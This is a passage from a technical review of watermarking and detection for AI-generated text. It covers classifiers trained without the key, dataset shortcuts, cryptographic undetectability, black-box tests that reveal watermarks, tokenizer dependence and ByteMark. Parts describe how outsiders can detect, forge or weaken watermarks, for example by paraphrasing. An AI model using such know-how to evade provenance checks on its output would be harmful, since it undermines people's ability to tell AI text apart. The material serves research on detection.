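| Trained rewriter | 0.901 | 0.656 |
| Trained rewriter, fewer trainable weights | 0.832 | 0.740 |

The direct classifier was the best detector on familiar data and the worst on M4. Its AUROC on M4 was 0.143, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so it must have learned a cue that pointed the opposite way in the new data. The advantage of training the rewriter is less certain. The larger trained version did worse on M4 than the untrained one. The smaller version's advantage showed only in the M4 results, and someone facing unfamiliar text would not have such results. Rewriting is also slow, taking 13.5 seconds for a 120-word text on a data-centre chip.

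### The negatives decide what the classifier learns

The positive examples are the texts a classifier should flag, and the negatives are all the others. Training reduces the loss using any difference it can find between the two, so what the classifier learns depends on the negatives. If the positives are watermarked texts from a LLaMA model, a simple way to check whether the classifier has learned to detect the watermark is to test it on unwatermarked text from the same model.

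| Negatives | Differences available to the classifier | Likely verdict on unmarked LLaMA text |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | AI style and the watermark | Watermarked, which is wrong |
| Unmarked text from the same LLaMA model | The watermark | Unmarked, if the watermark is learnable |
| Unmarked text from a Mistral model | LLaMA's style and the watermark | Watermarked, which is wrong |

A watermark classifier trained with human-written text as its negative examples is effectively an AI-text classifier, and often a narrow one. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) argues that such a detector learns the features of the AI texts in its training data, not of AI language in general. If the negatives come from Mistral, the classifier can succeed by recognising which model wrote a text. Even when the negatives come from the same model as the watermarked text, both classes must be generated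 with the same temperature and other settings, or the classifier may learn the difference in settings.

Nemecek and colleagues doubt that an outsider could obtain suitable unwatermarked text for training. A provider that watermarks everything never releases unmarked text from the same model, and unmarked text from elsewhere on the web would mainly teach the classifier to recognise differences between models or subjects. Their objection is weaker now that OpenAI lets developers switch its watermark on and off for selected models. Anyone can also run Google's published SynthID-Text code on an open model to produce both marked and unmarked text. The objection still holds for a service such as Claude, where the provider controls the watermark.

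An experiment in *REMARK-LLM* (2023) imitated the outsider's position. REMARK-LLM adds its watermark to text that a language model has already written. The researchers trained classifiers on 1,000 watermarked texts and 1,000 unmarked AI texts that were not the originals of the watermarked ones. They then tested the classifiers on 500 new AI texts and their watermarked versions, and the classifiers could not separate the two with confidence. The matched test was a good choice because the classifiers could not use differences in subject to tell the texts apart. They may have failed because the watermark leaves little for a classifier to find, or because 2,000 unmatched training examples were too few to find it.

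*DeepTextMark* (Munyer, 2023) used a sounder comparison but an easier watermark. The method marks a finished sentence by swapping one word for a near-synonym. It looks up replacements for each important word, builds a candidate sentence from each replacement, and keeps the candidate closest in meaning to the original, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. The method has no key, so its only detector is a trained classifier.

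The first version used 138,638 sentences from the Brown and Gutenberg collections of published English. Munyer watermarked half of them and left the rest unchanged, then used 75% for training and 25% for validation. The classifier was BERT with an extra processing layer. Munyer trained only the new layer for six passes through the data, then trained BERT as well for another 70 passes at a hundredth of the learning rate. Training the new layer first avoids damaging BERT's existing knowledge while that layer is still random. The classifier labelled 78.8% of validation sentences correctly.

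A later version used 34,489 sentences from the Dolly dataset, with about 17,000 in each class. Accuracy was 86.5% when the method changed one word per sentence and 94.9% when it changed several. On sentences from C4, the figures were 76.3% and 95.7%.

For longer texts, the classifier labels each sentence and takes the majority label. If each label is correct with probability 0.788 and the errors are independent, the majority label for five sentences is correct about 93% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, though, since a writer's unusual vocabulary could cause the classifier to mislabel sentence after sentence.

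DeepTextMark's classifier had the right negative examples, but the watermark it learned to detect was conspicuous. In the paper's examples, watermarking changed "sea monster" to "ocean monstrosity" and put "trench encyclopedism" into a passage about deep learning. A classifier can recognise such phrases as odd English. SynthID-Text chooses among words that are already probable under the model, so it doesn't introduce odd phrases in this way, and DeepTextMark's accuracy is poor evidence that a classifier could recognise it.

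### Shortcuts and how to block them

Even with suitable negatives, the classes may differ in ways the researchers did not intend. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found such differences in three widely used sets of scientific abstracts. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, typically every 76 characters, whereas most AI abstracts had much longer lines. In one set, checking for a double space was enough to classify 99% of the texts correctly.

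They measured the damage with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A class's F1 score combines the share of its texts that the classifier identifies with the share of texts given that label that actually belong to the class. RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 on each of the three sets after training on it. On four other datasets without the formatting difference, it scored 0.333, the same as a classifier that gives every text the same label. DeBERTa, a similar encoder, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the original sets because its tokenizer discards line breaks.

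The remedy is to give all texts the same spacing, quotation marks and dashes before training. This raised RoBERTa's average on the four other datasets from 0.333 to 0.652. To check a trained detector, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed only the formatting of AI texts to match the human ones. On the three sets, this lowered one public detector's average AI score by 0.20 to 0.27 more than a comparable edit that kept the AI formatting.

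*Length* is another easy cue. In *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, human stories averaged 6,418 words and AI stories 4,523. When the researchers selected 2,754 test stories so that the two classes had similar lengths, their classifier's macro-F1 stayed at 93.2%, so length did not explain its success. Researchers can also match lengths before training, as *Detecting the Machine* (2026) did for 46,726 human and ChatGPT answers. Nemecek and colleagues avoided the problem by having the generator write about 200 tokens every time.

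Even when lengths are matched, one threshold does not suit every text length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that scores for human texts vary more as the texts get shorter, because each score averages fewer tokens. Suppose a detector averages independent token scores, and its threshold gives a false positive rate of 1% at 400 tokens. At 50 tokens the spread is √8 times as large, and the same threshold wrongly flags about 20% of human texts. The paper's solution is to set thresholds by length and to answer "not enough text" when a passage is too short for useful detection.

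Experiments on Kazakh text in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) support setting a separate threshold for each text length. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts as AI-written. Adding shorter texts to the training data and matching the lengths of human and AI texts more closely reduced this to 13.2%. Also setting the threshold on human excerpts of that length reduced it to 1.3%, and the classifier still caught 67.3% of the AI excerpts. The same kind of threshold worked better with the original training data, catching 79.4% at a false positive rate of 1.5%.

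A classifier can use *topic* as a shortcut if, say, the watermarked texts are mostly news and the unmarked ones mostly recipes. Researchers can control for this by using the same prompts for both classes, or by pairing each human answer with an AI answer to the same question. They can then check the results topic by topic. StoryScope found no significant difference in accuracy across six topics (p = 0.46), but some topics may have had as few as 20 test prompts, which would be too few to detect a modest difference.

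*Prompt wording* can give AI text a recognisable style. If every AI text in the training data answers a request to "make this more formal", the classifier may learn to detect formality. Hao and colleagues drew at random from 200 differently worded rewriting prompts. Using these instead of a single prompt raised the AUROC of a detector based on an untrained rewriter from 0.730 to 0.757. The researchers also deleted openings such as "Sure, here is a", which would have identified the AI texts. If each prompt is used to generate both watermarked and unwatermarked text, a watermark classifier can't tell them apart by the prompt's wording, but testing on new wordings is still worthwhile.

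A random split can distort the test score by putting answers to the same prompt in both the training and test data. Suppose a generator answers a question once with the watermark and once without. If the watermarked answer is in the training data, the classifier may remember its content and wrongly flag the unmarked answer in the test. If the generator wrote several watermarked answers to that question, remembering one would help the classifier label the others correctly, which would inflate the score. Splitting the data by prompt avoids both problems because all texts from a given prompt stay on the same side. Voznyuk and Grabovoy similarly kept near-duplicate texts together, which reduced average macro-F1 by only 0.005 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for DeBERTa. The effect could be larger in a dataset with many answers to only a few prompts.

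## What can a classifier learn about a watermark without the secret key?

Even with well-matched training texts, a classifier without the key can only learn patterns that the watermark repeats across texts. Some watermarks use the same pattern in every text, while others vary it so much that a classifier would need an enormous number of examples to find it.

### Fixed and changing word lists

Take a green-list watermark with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and suppose that green words hold half of the model's probability at every step. Since this δ multiplies the weight of each green word by 7.39, the total weight becomes 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 = 4.19, and the probabilities change by these factors:

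- green words: 7.39 / 4.19 = 1.76
- red words: 1 / 4.19 = 0.24

If the green list never changes, word counts reveal the watermark. A word that makes up 1% of unmarked text makes up 1.76% of watermarked text if it is green and 0.24% if it is not. With about 22 texts of 200 tokens in each class, the rise is three times as large as the chance variation. A classifier that has learned which words are green can then count them much as the keyholder does. It would find about 176 in a watermarked 200-token text, where chance would give 100, an excess of nearly 11 standard deviations.

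Kirchenbauer's design instead draws a new list for each preceding token. A given word is green after about half of those tokens and red after the rest, so its frequency changes by an average factor of (1.76 + 0.24) / 2 = 1, and counting words reveals almost nothing about the watermark. The pattern is in pairs of adjacent tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each contain fewer than one in 10,000 of them. If the list depends on four preceding tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences.

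A classifier can still learn a little from word counts, because the two factors cancel exactly only over many preceding tokens. If a word follows 100 different tokens equally often, its overall frequency typically shifts by about 7.6%. The amount of text needed to detect a shift is proportional to the inverse square of the shift's size, so this one takes about 1,600 texts per class instead of 22.

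Common pairs also help the classifier. Suppose it learns only the colours of pairs that make up a tenth of all text. It can then judge 20 tokens in a 200-token text. About 17.6 of them would be green if the text were watermarked, compared with 10 if it were not, an excess of 3.4 standard deviations. The real gain would be smaller, since the most common pairs often occur where the model has little choice of wording.

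### What cryptography can guarantee

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, asked whether a watermark could leave nothing at all for an outsider to learn. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original. This must hold even when the algorithm chooses its own prompts and adapts them to earlier answers. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, gives a formal version, which in simplified notation is:

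|P(D answers 1 with the original model) − P(D answers 1 with the watermarked model)| ≤ negl(λ)

D is any algorithm whose running time is at most polynomial in λ, the number that sets the strength of the cryptography. The term negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. D can also query the original model for comparison.

The definition covers trained classifiers. An outsider could collect text from both models and train a network on it. If the network did noticeably better than guessing on new text, the whole procedure would be an efficient way to distinguish the models, which the definition rules out. More examples or a larger network would not help unless the computation became infeasibly large. *SoK* uses the same reasoning to argue that any measure of text quality that a computer can calculate efficiently must be the same for both models.

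The guarantee depends on pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a key and which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones without that key. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) uses them in a proof for its own watermark. The proof compares the watermark with a copy that uses truly random numbers. If that copy produces text exactly as the unmarked model does, then an efficient algorithm that recognises the real watermark without the key must be distinguishing pseudorandom numbers from random ones, which contradicts the assumption.

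Christ and colleagues need only assume that one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) obtains an undetectable watermark, under certain conditions, from the assumption that no efficient method can learn a particular kind of hidden rule from examples when some of the answers are wrong.

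None of these guarantees holds against an observer with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible key. *SoK* therefore defines undetectability only for efficient algorithms.

### Why distortion-free does not mean undetectable

A user can detect a watermark without the key if it keeps reusing the same pseudorandom numbers. In the earlier weather example, Aaronson's rule chose "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". If a user sends that prompt ten times and the key and preceding tokens stay the same, the next word is "grey" every time. An unmarked model would repeat a single word ten times in about one of every 1,000 such trials. The watermark is still distortion-free because half of all keys would have produced "overcast" instead, but the user sees the output of only one key.

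Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, distinguish three meanings of "distortion-free". A watermark may preserve the model's probabilities for a single token, for one whole response, or for any number of responses taken together. They prove that no watermark can do the last of these if it ever reuses a seed. Reducing the resulting bias also weakens the watermark.

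Existing designs must eventually reuse seeds, because one secret key supplies a limited number of them. If a design takes its seed from the token's position, the number of seeds is limited to the length of the longest response, which Wu and colleagues put at 10,000 to 1 million tokens. Using a new secret key for every response would avoid reuse but bring back the false positives that come from testing many keys.

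SynthID-Text has the same weakness in a milder form. When two responses reach the same context under the same key, its tournament makes them more likely to choose the same next token.

A watermark can avoid this problem by making repeated seeds extremely unlikely. For example, it can leave the start of each response unmarked until the model has made enough random choices that the opening is practically unique, then compute the seed from that opening. However, short or predictable responses may never receive a watermark.

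### Testing a whole model

An outsider who can send a model many prompts can exploit these repetitions without any training data. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) built a statistical test for each of three watermark families, and each test requires only sending prompts and reading the answers.

The green-list test prompts the model to finish a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. It varies the sentence's opening and the digits just before the answer. An unmarked model may choose one fruit more often, but that bias should not depend strongly on the digits. A green-list watermark changes the bias when the digits change, whatever the opening. Gloaguen and colleagues used ten openings and nine digits and estimated each bias from 100 answers.

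Another test detects watermarks that take their random numbers from a fixed, repeating list. Each response starts at a random place in the list, so with the same prompt and settings, the same starting place always gives the same response. For a list of k numbers and n responses, the expected number of different responses is:

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

The researchers collected 1,000 responses of 50 tokens each to the prompt "This is the story of". An unmarked model should give about 1,000 distinct responses. A watermark that uses a list of 256 numbers gives only about 251, and one that uses a list of 2,048 gives about 791. On Mistral-7B, the median p-values were about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ for the shorter list and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the longer one.

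The last test is for watermarks that switch off when a context recurs, to avoid reusing a seed. It compares 75 answers generated with the watermark on to 75 answers to the same question generated with it off.

In the main experiments, which included Mistral and LLaMA models, each test gave a median p-value below 0.05 only when the model carried a watermark from the family that the test was designed to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that the green-list test costs under $3 and each of the others under 30 cents. They also report that their approach extends to SynthID-Text. They found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but those models are much older than the watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026.

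The tests could miss a watermark based on a new idea. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the scheme of Christ and colleagues a promising candidate, but not yet practical. They tried a version of Aaronson's watermark that borrows similar ideas. It was harder to detect without the key, but it also gave the keyholder a weaker signal.

A positive result shows that a model has a watermark. A teacher can't use this test to judge a single letter, because the teacher can't collect 1,000 more responses from the letter's source. To judge one text, a classifier must already have learned the watermark's pattern from other texts.

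### Classifiers that judge single texts

In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (2023), Karanpartap Singh and James Zou compared two watermarks on Llama-2-7B. The model continued 1,003 passages of up to 50 words from Wikipedia, news sites and scientific abstracts, with and without a watermark. OpenAI's embedding model converted each continuation into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers trained a small neural network and a simpler classifier, logistic regression, on these numbers.

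| Watermark | Network accuracy | Network AUROC | Logistic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, γ = 0.25, δ = 4 | 71% | 0.75 | About 56% |
| Distortion-free, list of 256 numbers | Above 80% | 0.926 | Near 75% |

The network missed 30.8% of texts with the green-list watermark and wrongly flagged 30.4% of unmarked ones, which is too many errors for practical use. Its accuracy held up when it was trained on one of the three collections and tested on the other two, so it had not simply memorised the subjects.

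A δ of 4 is strong. If the green words start with a quarter of the probability, the watermark makes them 3.8 times as likely, and about 95% of the tokens are green. Someone with the key would find overwhelming evidence of the watermark in 200 such tokens, so the network was finding only a small part of it. Accuracy rose with δ, and at δ = 2 the network could not recognise the watermark well.

The green-list design may explain why the network succeeded at all. The scheme computes hash values for the candidate word and the three tokens before it, and the smallest of the four values helps determine the seed. On average, the smallest value belongs to the candidate word about a quarter of the time. In those cases, the word's colour doesn't depend on the preceding tokens, so some of the watermark shows up in ordinary word counts.

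### Why the distortion-free watermark was easier to spot

Surprisingly, the watermark designed to preserve the model's probabilities was the easier one to recognise. The most likely reason is that all the texts used the same 256 sets of random numbers. The watermark applies Aaronson's rule but takes its numbers from this fixed list instead of computing them from the preceding words.

Such a list can skew word counts. Suppose a word has a 1% chance of coming next at every step. Under Aaronson's rule, it is rarely chosen unless its random number is above about 0.98. In a list of 256 positions, such a word has about five numbers that high on average, but by chance one such word may have eight and another only two. The first word then appears about four times as often as the second in text after text, although the model gives them equal probability. A different key would make different words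 more frequent, so the watermark is still distortion-free when averaged over keys.

*WaterPool* (Huang and Wan, 2024) provides evidence for this explanation. Huang and Wan gave OPT-1.3B about 3,000 web passages to continue and collected 20 outputs of 50 to 70 tokens for each. They measured the share of three-token sequences that were distinct across all the outputs, as well as perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a scoring model.

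| Text | Distinct three-token sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 76.2% | 7.8 |
| Green list | 73.6% | 9.6 |
| Distortion-free, reused list | 59.2% | 7.8 |
| Same rule, fresh key for each output | 76.2% | 7.8 |

Individual distortion-free texts were as predictable as unmarked ones, but they resembled each other much more than unmarked texts did. Using a fresh key for each output removed this difference, so reusing the list must have caused it. The effect was probably larger here than in Singh and Zou's experiment, which had only one watermarked output per prompt.

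Key reuse may not fully explain Singh and Zou's result. They also had GPT-3.5 compare the watermarked and unmarked continuations. It chose the unmarked version 67.5% of the time and the distortion-free version 25.3% of the time, almost the same split as for the strong green-list watermark. A distortion-free watermark should cause no such preference when averaged over keys. Their single key may have been unlucky, or the watermarking code may have differed from ordinary generation in some other setting. Running the same code with fresh random numbers would have helped separate these explanations.

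### Four lists that stay fixed for a whole text

The topic-based watermark of Nemecek and colleagues gives a classifier a simpler pattern to learn. It divides the vocabulary into four lists, for animals, technology, sports and medicine, and favours one of them throughout a response. Most words do not clearly fit any of these subjects, so the method spreads them across the lists in random order.

The BERT classifier described earlier was nearly perfect on Gemma-7B but less accurate on OPT-6.7B, where most of its errors were missed watermarks. At δ = 2, it had an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.75. If F1 refers to the watermarked class, the classifier caught about 300 of the 500 watermarked texts and wrongly flagged very few of the 500 unmarked ones.

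The researchers also compared the most common words in 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unmarked texts and found no systematic increase in topic words. They took this as evidence that frequency analysis would not expose the watermark, but the comparison pooled texts from all four topics. If each topic's word list holds a quarter of the probability, δ = 2 makes the favoured words 2.85 times as likely and the others 0.385 times as likely. Over four equally common topics, a word's average multiplier is 0.25 × 2.85 + 0.75 × 0.385 = 1, so the pooled counts can look normal even though each text strongly favours one list. BERT classifies each text separately, so it can learn which words tend to appear together.

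It is less clear why Gemma's watermark was so much easier to recognise. Nemecek and colleagues noticed that word use was slightly more even in Gemma's watermarked texts than in its unmarked ones, and they suspect that BERT used this difference. On Gemma, the classifier was almost as accurate as the test that uses the secret lists, which had an accuracy of 99.4%. On OPT, that test was far better than the classifier at ranking texts, with an AUROC of 0.996.

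### A failure that proves little

All three classifiers in the *REMARK-LLM* experiment described earlier (a small transformer, BERT-base and BERT-large) failed to detect the watermark. Each had an accuracy of 50.00% and an F1 score of 0 on a test set in which half the texts were watermarked.

An F1 score of 0 means the classifier correctly identified none of the watermarked texts. To reach 50% accuracy as well, it must have labelled every test text as unmarked. This can happen because the classifier found no pattern, because its training failed, or because its threshold was too high. The paper reports only accuracy and F1 for this test, not the AUROC, which would have shown whether watermarked texts tended to score higher than unmarked ones.

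The result is surprising because this watermark often damages the text in ways one might expect a classifier to notice. REMARK-LLM uses a neural network to rewrite finished text so that a second network can read a hidden message in it. In one of the paper's examples, "It can be hard to explain it in simple terms" becomes "It can be hard directly explain exactly in simple terms". The watermark also leaves a pattern that a neural network can learn. When the researchers hid eight bits in 80 tokens of ChatGPT-written abstracts, the second network recovered 93.5% of the hidden bits, although it had the advantage of training together with the network that wrote the message.

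### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What stays the same across texts | Training texts | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Zou, green list | Word colours in each short context | About 1,000 pairs | 71% |
| Singh and Zou, distortion-free | A list of 256 sets of random numbers | About 1,000 pairs | Above 80% |
| Nemecek and colleagues, OPT | Four word lists | 2,000, unpaired | 80% to 83% |
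| Nemecek and colleagues, Gemma | Four word lists | 2,000, unpaired | 99% |
| *REMARK-LLM* | The rewriting network's habits | 2,000, unpaired | 50% |

Every experiment had about 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unmarked examples, so the number of training texts cannot explain the disagreement. Pairing, which keeps the subject the same in both classes, does not explain it either. Nemecek and colleagues used separate prompts for the two classes and still reached 99% with BERT-base, one of the models that failed in the REMARK-LLM experiment.

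Reuse of the key fits the results better. The classifiers did best when the watermark reused a small set of lists or random numbers, and worse when the pattern depended on the surrounding words. The watermark's strength also matters. Accuracy rose with δ in Singh and Zou's experiments, though raising δ from 2 to 3 improved Nemecek and colleagues' result on OPT by only three percentage points. These comparisons are rough because the experiments also used different generators and classifiers. The REMARK-LLM result does not fit the pattern and may reflect failed training.

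The number of examples would matter much more for a watermark whose pattern changes with several preceding words. A thousand texts would cover almost none of the possible combinations of those words, so a failure at that scale would not rule out success with millions. None of these three studies trained a classifier on SynthID-Text, the design behind Google's and Anthropic's watermarks. A developer could generate millions of labelled examples by running Google's code on an open model, but their watermark would be made with the developer's own key. A classifier that learned which words that key favours would learn nothing about which words Google's or Anthropic's keys favour.

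## Do detectors that hold the key work across model families?

A detector that has the key can check text from any model family that uses the watermark, but it must split the text into the same tokens as the generator did.

### Why the test needs the tokenizer but not the model

The standard scores use only the key and the text's token IDs. They don't depend on the probabilities the generator assigned to those tokens, so a laptop can test text from a model far too large to run on it.

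The token numbers depend entirely on the tokenizer. Wang and Li show how six tokenizers handle the word "watermark":

| Tokenizer | Pieces | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | watermark | 88006 |
| Pythia | waterm, ark | 37385, 782 |
| OpenLLaMA | water, mark | 1536, 3630 |
| GPT-Neo | water, mark | 1660, 4102 |
| OPT | water, mark | 514, 6920 |
| TinyLlama | wat, erm, ark | 16699, 837, 935 |

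Suppose Qwen2.5 writes "a watermark", and its token for "watermark", 88006, is green after its token for "a". OPT's tokenizer splits "watermark" into tokens 514 and 6920, so a tester using it looks up the colour of 514 after OPT's token for "a", then the colour of 6920 after 514. Each is green with probability γ, regardless of the colour of Qwen's token.

Tokenizers that split a word in the same place can still give the hash different inputs, because the hash acts on the tokens' numbers. OpenLLaMA, GPT-Neo and OPT all split "watermark" into "water" and "mark" but number the pieces differently. Even "model", which is a single token in all six tokenizers, has a different number in each.

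With the wrong tokenizer, the surplus of green tokens disappears over a whole text. In the earlier example, 80 of 200 tokens were green where chance would give 50, and z was 4.9. The wrong tokenizer might split the same text into 210 tokens, about 52 of them green, so z would be close to 0. Unmarked text gives the same result, so the tester can't tell from z that the tokenizer was wrong.

Developers also change tokenizers within a model family. Wang and Li surveyed 35 public tokenizers, including two from DeepSeek with 100,015 and 128,815 entries. A tester who used the older tokenizer would probably miss a watermark in DeepSeek-V3 text, even with the right key. But two developers who used the same tokenizer and key could share one test.

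### How much detection depends on the tokenizer

To measure the effect, Wang and Li generated watermarked text with Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OpenLLaMA-3B. They gave each model 500 prompts from each of three sources: web pages, Wikipedia and long answers to questions. They tested every text with the generator's own tokenizer and with five others, setting each threshold so that it flagged 1% of 1,000 human-written texts from the same source.

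| Watermark | TPR at 1% FPR, right tokenizer | TPR at 1% FPR, wrong tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6% | 1.5% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 0.6% |
| Aaronson's rule, reused list of random numbers | 99.9% | 1.4% |

A detector that flagged texts at random would also catch about 1%, so using the wrong tokenizer removed essentially all of the signal. With the right tokenizer, the model family made little difference. The green-list test caught 98.4% to 100% of texts in all nine combinations of model and source, and the SynthID-Text test caught at least 99.8%.

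These conditions were favourable because the models were small and, for the green list, ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of freedom in word choice.

The green-list test sometimes ranked texts worse than chance when it used the wrong tokenizer. With OpenLLaMA's tokenizer, its AUROC on Qwen's Wikipedia texts was 0.26. The likely cause is the fixed key, which may by chance have made common word pairs in the human texts green more often than those in Qwen's texts.

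Some watermarks mark whole sentences instead of tokens. The software writes several candidate sentences, converts each into an embedding and keeps one whose embedding meets a secret condition. To detect the watermark, a tester needs the same embedding model rather than the same tokenizer. Wang and Li tested four such methods on web text. They detected 92% to 99.8% of watermarked texts with the same embedding model and 4% to 9% on average with other models.

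Changing the generator can also weaken a sentence watermark. SimMark, one of the four, caught 92% of texts from the model its developers had used but only 62% of texts from Pythia-1.4B, even with the correct embedding model. These methods also use a lot of computation. In a speed test, they generated between 10 and 119 tokens for every token they kept.

### What it costs to try every tokenizer

A tester who knows the key but not the generator can try several tokenizers, but this adds the false positives described earlier. When Wang and Li tried six, each with a threshold set for 1% false positives, the green-list and SynthID-Text tests both flagged 5.8% of human texts. This is almost the rate expected from six independent tests, because each tokenizer produces a new set of colours or bits and so gives a human text another chance of a high score.

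The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate among the tests. With six tests, each runs at 0.167%, and the combined rate cannot exceed 1%, even if the tests are not independent. Alternatively, the tester can run all six tests on many human texts, take the highest score for each text, and set one threshold that only 1% of those highest scores exceed.

Under the normal approximation, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from z = 2.33 to z = 2.94, so a text needs to be about 1.6 times as long to reach it. A text with a z of 4.9 still passes easily, but the detector could miss the watermark in a short or heavily edited text.

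The search also fails if the correct tokenizer is not among the candidates, which may happen when a commercial model's tokenizer is secret. The correction still limits false accusations, but the tester has almost no chance of finding the watermark.

### A watermark in the bytes of the text

ByteMark, the method that Wang and Li propose, makes the search unnecessary. Computers commonly store text in a format called UTF-8, which represents each character as one to four bytes. The word "watermark" is the same nine bytes whichever model wrote it. Before each token, the generator's software takes these steps:

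1. It combines the key, the last eight bytes of the response and a possible next byte to produce a number u between 0 and 1.
2. It computes u for each byte of a candidate token, moving the eight-byte window along as it goes, and averages the results.
3. It adds δ = 2 to the raw scores of the quarter of the vocabulary with the highest averages.
4. It draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

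For example, if the three bytes of "tea" have u values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the token's average is 0.6. The generator still needs its own tokenizer to know which bytes each token would add. The tester needs only the text, the key and the public rules, and recomputes u for every byte. Without the watermark, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The test statistic is

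z = √(12m) × (average u − 1/2)

where m is the number of distinct combinations of preceding bytes and next byte, each counted once. A text with 417 combinations and an average u of 0.568 has a z of 4.8, about the median for a sample of 50 watermarked texts.

At a 1% false-positive rate, ByteMark caught 99.5% of watermarked texts on average, and at least 97.8% for every pairing of model and source. The theoretical false-positive rates were also close to the measured ones. The normal approximation predicts that 2.28% of human texts will have a z above 2, and the measured rates were 1.9% to 2.4% on English, German and Chinese text. When the researchers counted every occurrence of repeated combinations, the rate on Chinese text rose to 5.1%.

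A single test can also detect a watermark throughout a document that several models wrote. Pythia, Qwen and OpenLLaMA each wrote part of one text using the same key. A green-list test found the watermark only in the part whose tokenizer it used, while ByteMark's signal was about equally strong throughout. ByteMark slowed generation only slightly, to 97.4% of normal speed.

ByteMark has no special protection against rewriting by a model that doesn't use it. After the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote the texts, ByteMark's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the green list. When DIPPER added the same ByteMark watermark while rewriting, the AUROC was above 0.999, but that score reflects detection of the new watermark.

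ByteMark may also leave a pattern that does not depend on the key. An average over a few bytes varies more than an average over many, so if the cutoff for the top quarter were 0.6, a one-byte token would exceed it 40% of the time and a ten-byte token about 14%. The watermark should therefore make short tokens more likely under any key, and a classifier might learn to detect this. Wang and Li measured detection and speed, but not how the watermark affects text quality.

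All 35 tokenizers in the survey, including ones from LLaMA, Mistral and DeepSeek models, could supply the bytes that ByteMark needs, so the main obstacle to using it across companies is the shared key. Every participating company must have the key, and a leak at any one of them would expose the watermark for all. A positive result also wouldn't identify which company's model wrote the text.

A central service could instead hold every company's key and tokenizer and run all the tests, which would let companies keep different keys. With 20 companies, each test would need a false-positive rate of 0.05% to keep the overall rate at 1%. To reach the threshold, a text would then have to be about twice as long as in a single test at 1%. The service would also be an attractive target for theft.

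### SynthID-Text's trained scorer

Google's SynthID-Text can use a trained Bayesian detector instead of simply averaging a text's bits. Dathathri and colleagues developed this detector to recover some of the detection power that the watermark may lose when a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, a method that speeds up generation. The detector estimates the probability that a text is watermarked by comparing how likely its bits would be with and without the watermark. It needs the key to compute those bits, so it is not a watermark classifier in the sense of the previous section.

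Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) explains how developers can train a detector. They choose 20 to 30 secret numbers, generate watermarked and unmarked text with their own model, and train the detector on at least 10,000 examples. Several models can share a detector if they use the same tokenizer and secret numbers, but the training data must include text from each model.

The tokenizer requirement follows from the way SynthID-Text computes its bits. The need for examples from every model is less obvious, but one tournament round shows a likely reason. Let C be the chance that two independent draws from the model's probabilities give the same token. Averaged over all keys, the chosen token has a bit of 1 with probability

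3/4 − C/4

In the weather example, C is 0.375, so the probability that a bit is 1 is 0.656 in watermarked text, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. A bit of 1 therefore multiplies the odds of a watermark by 0.656 / 0.5 = 1.31, and a bit of 0 multiplies them by 0.69. For a much more predictable model with C = 0.9, the probability is only 0.525, and the multipliers are 1.05 and 0.95.

Suppose a scorer learned its multipliers from the first model, and the second model generates a watermarked text of 200 tokens with 105 ones and 95 zeros. If the text was equally likely beforehand to be watermarked or not, the correct multipliers give odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the watermark, while the scorer's multipliers give odds of more than 1,000 to 1 against it. In this simple case, a new threshold would solve the problem, because more ones always give a higher score and the scorer would still rank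 texts correctly. With 30 rounds, the scorer must also learn a weight for each round, and the best weights can differ between models.

### A detection network that developers can publish

If a company publishes its key, anyone can forge the watermark. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, tried to solve this with two neural networks. A secret network determines whether a token is green from that token and the four before it. A separate detection network takes the token IDs of the whole text. The developer can publish this network because it outputs only whether the text is watermarked.

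Liu and colleagues trained the detection network on 10,000 random sequences of token numbers, with no real writing. They coloured the sequences with the secret network and labelled each one by whether its z exceeded a threshold. The detection network learned to approximate the z-test, and its training did not depend on any model's style or subject matter. The network does depend on the tokenizer, because the same number stands for different text in another vocabulary.

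The two networks share the layers that turn each token number into an embedding. The researchers kept these layers fixed while training the detection network, and its success depended on them. The table shows the share of watermarked web-text continuations that each detector missed:

| Generator | Z-test with the secret network | Detection network | Detection network without the shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
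| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 99.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.4% | 4.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1.0% | 3.2% | 81.0% |

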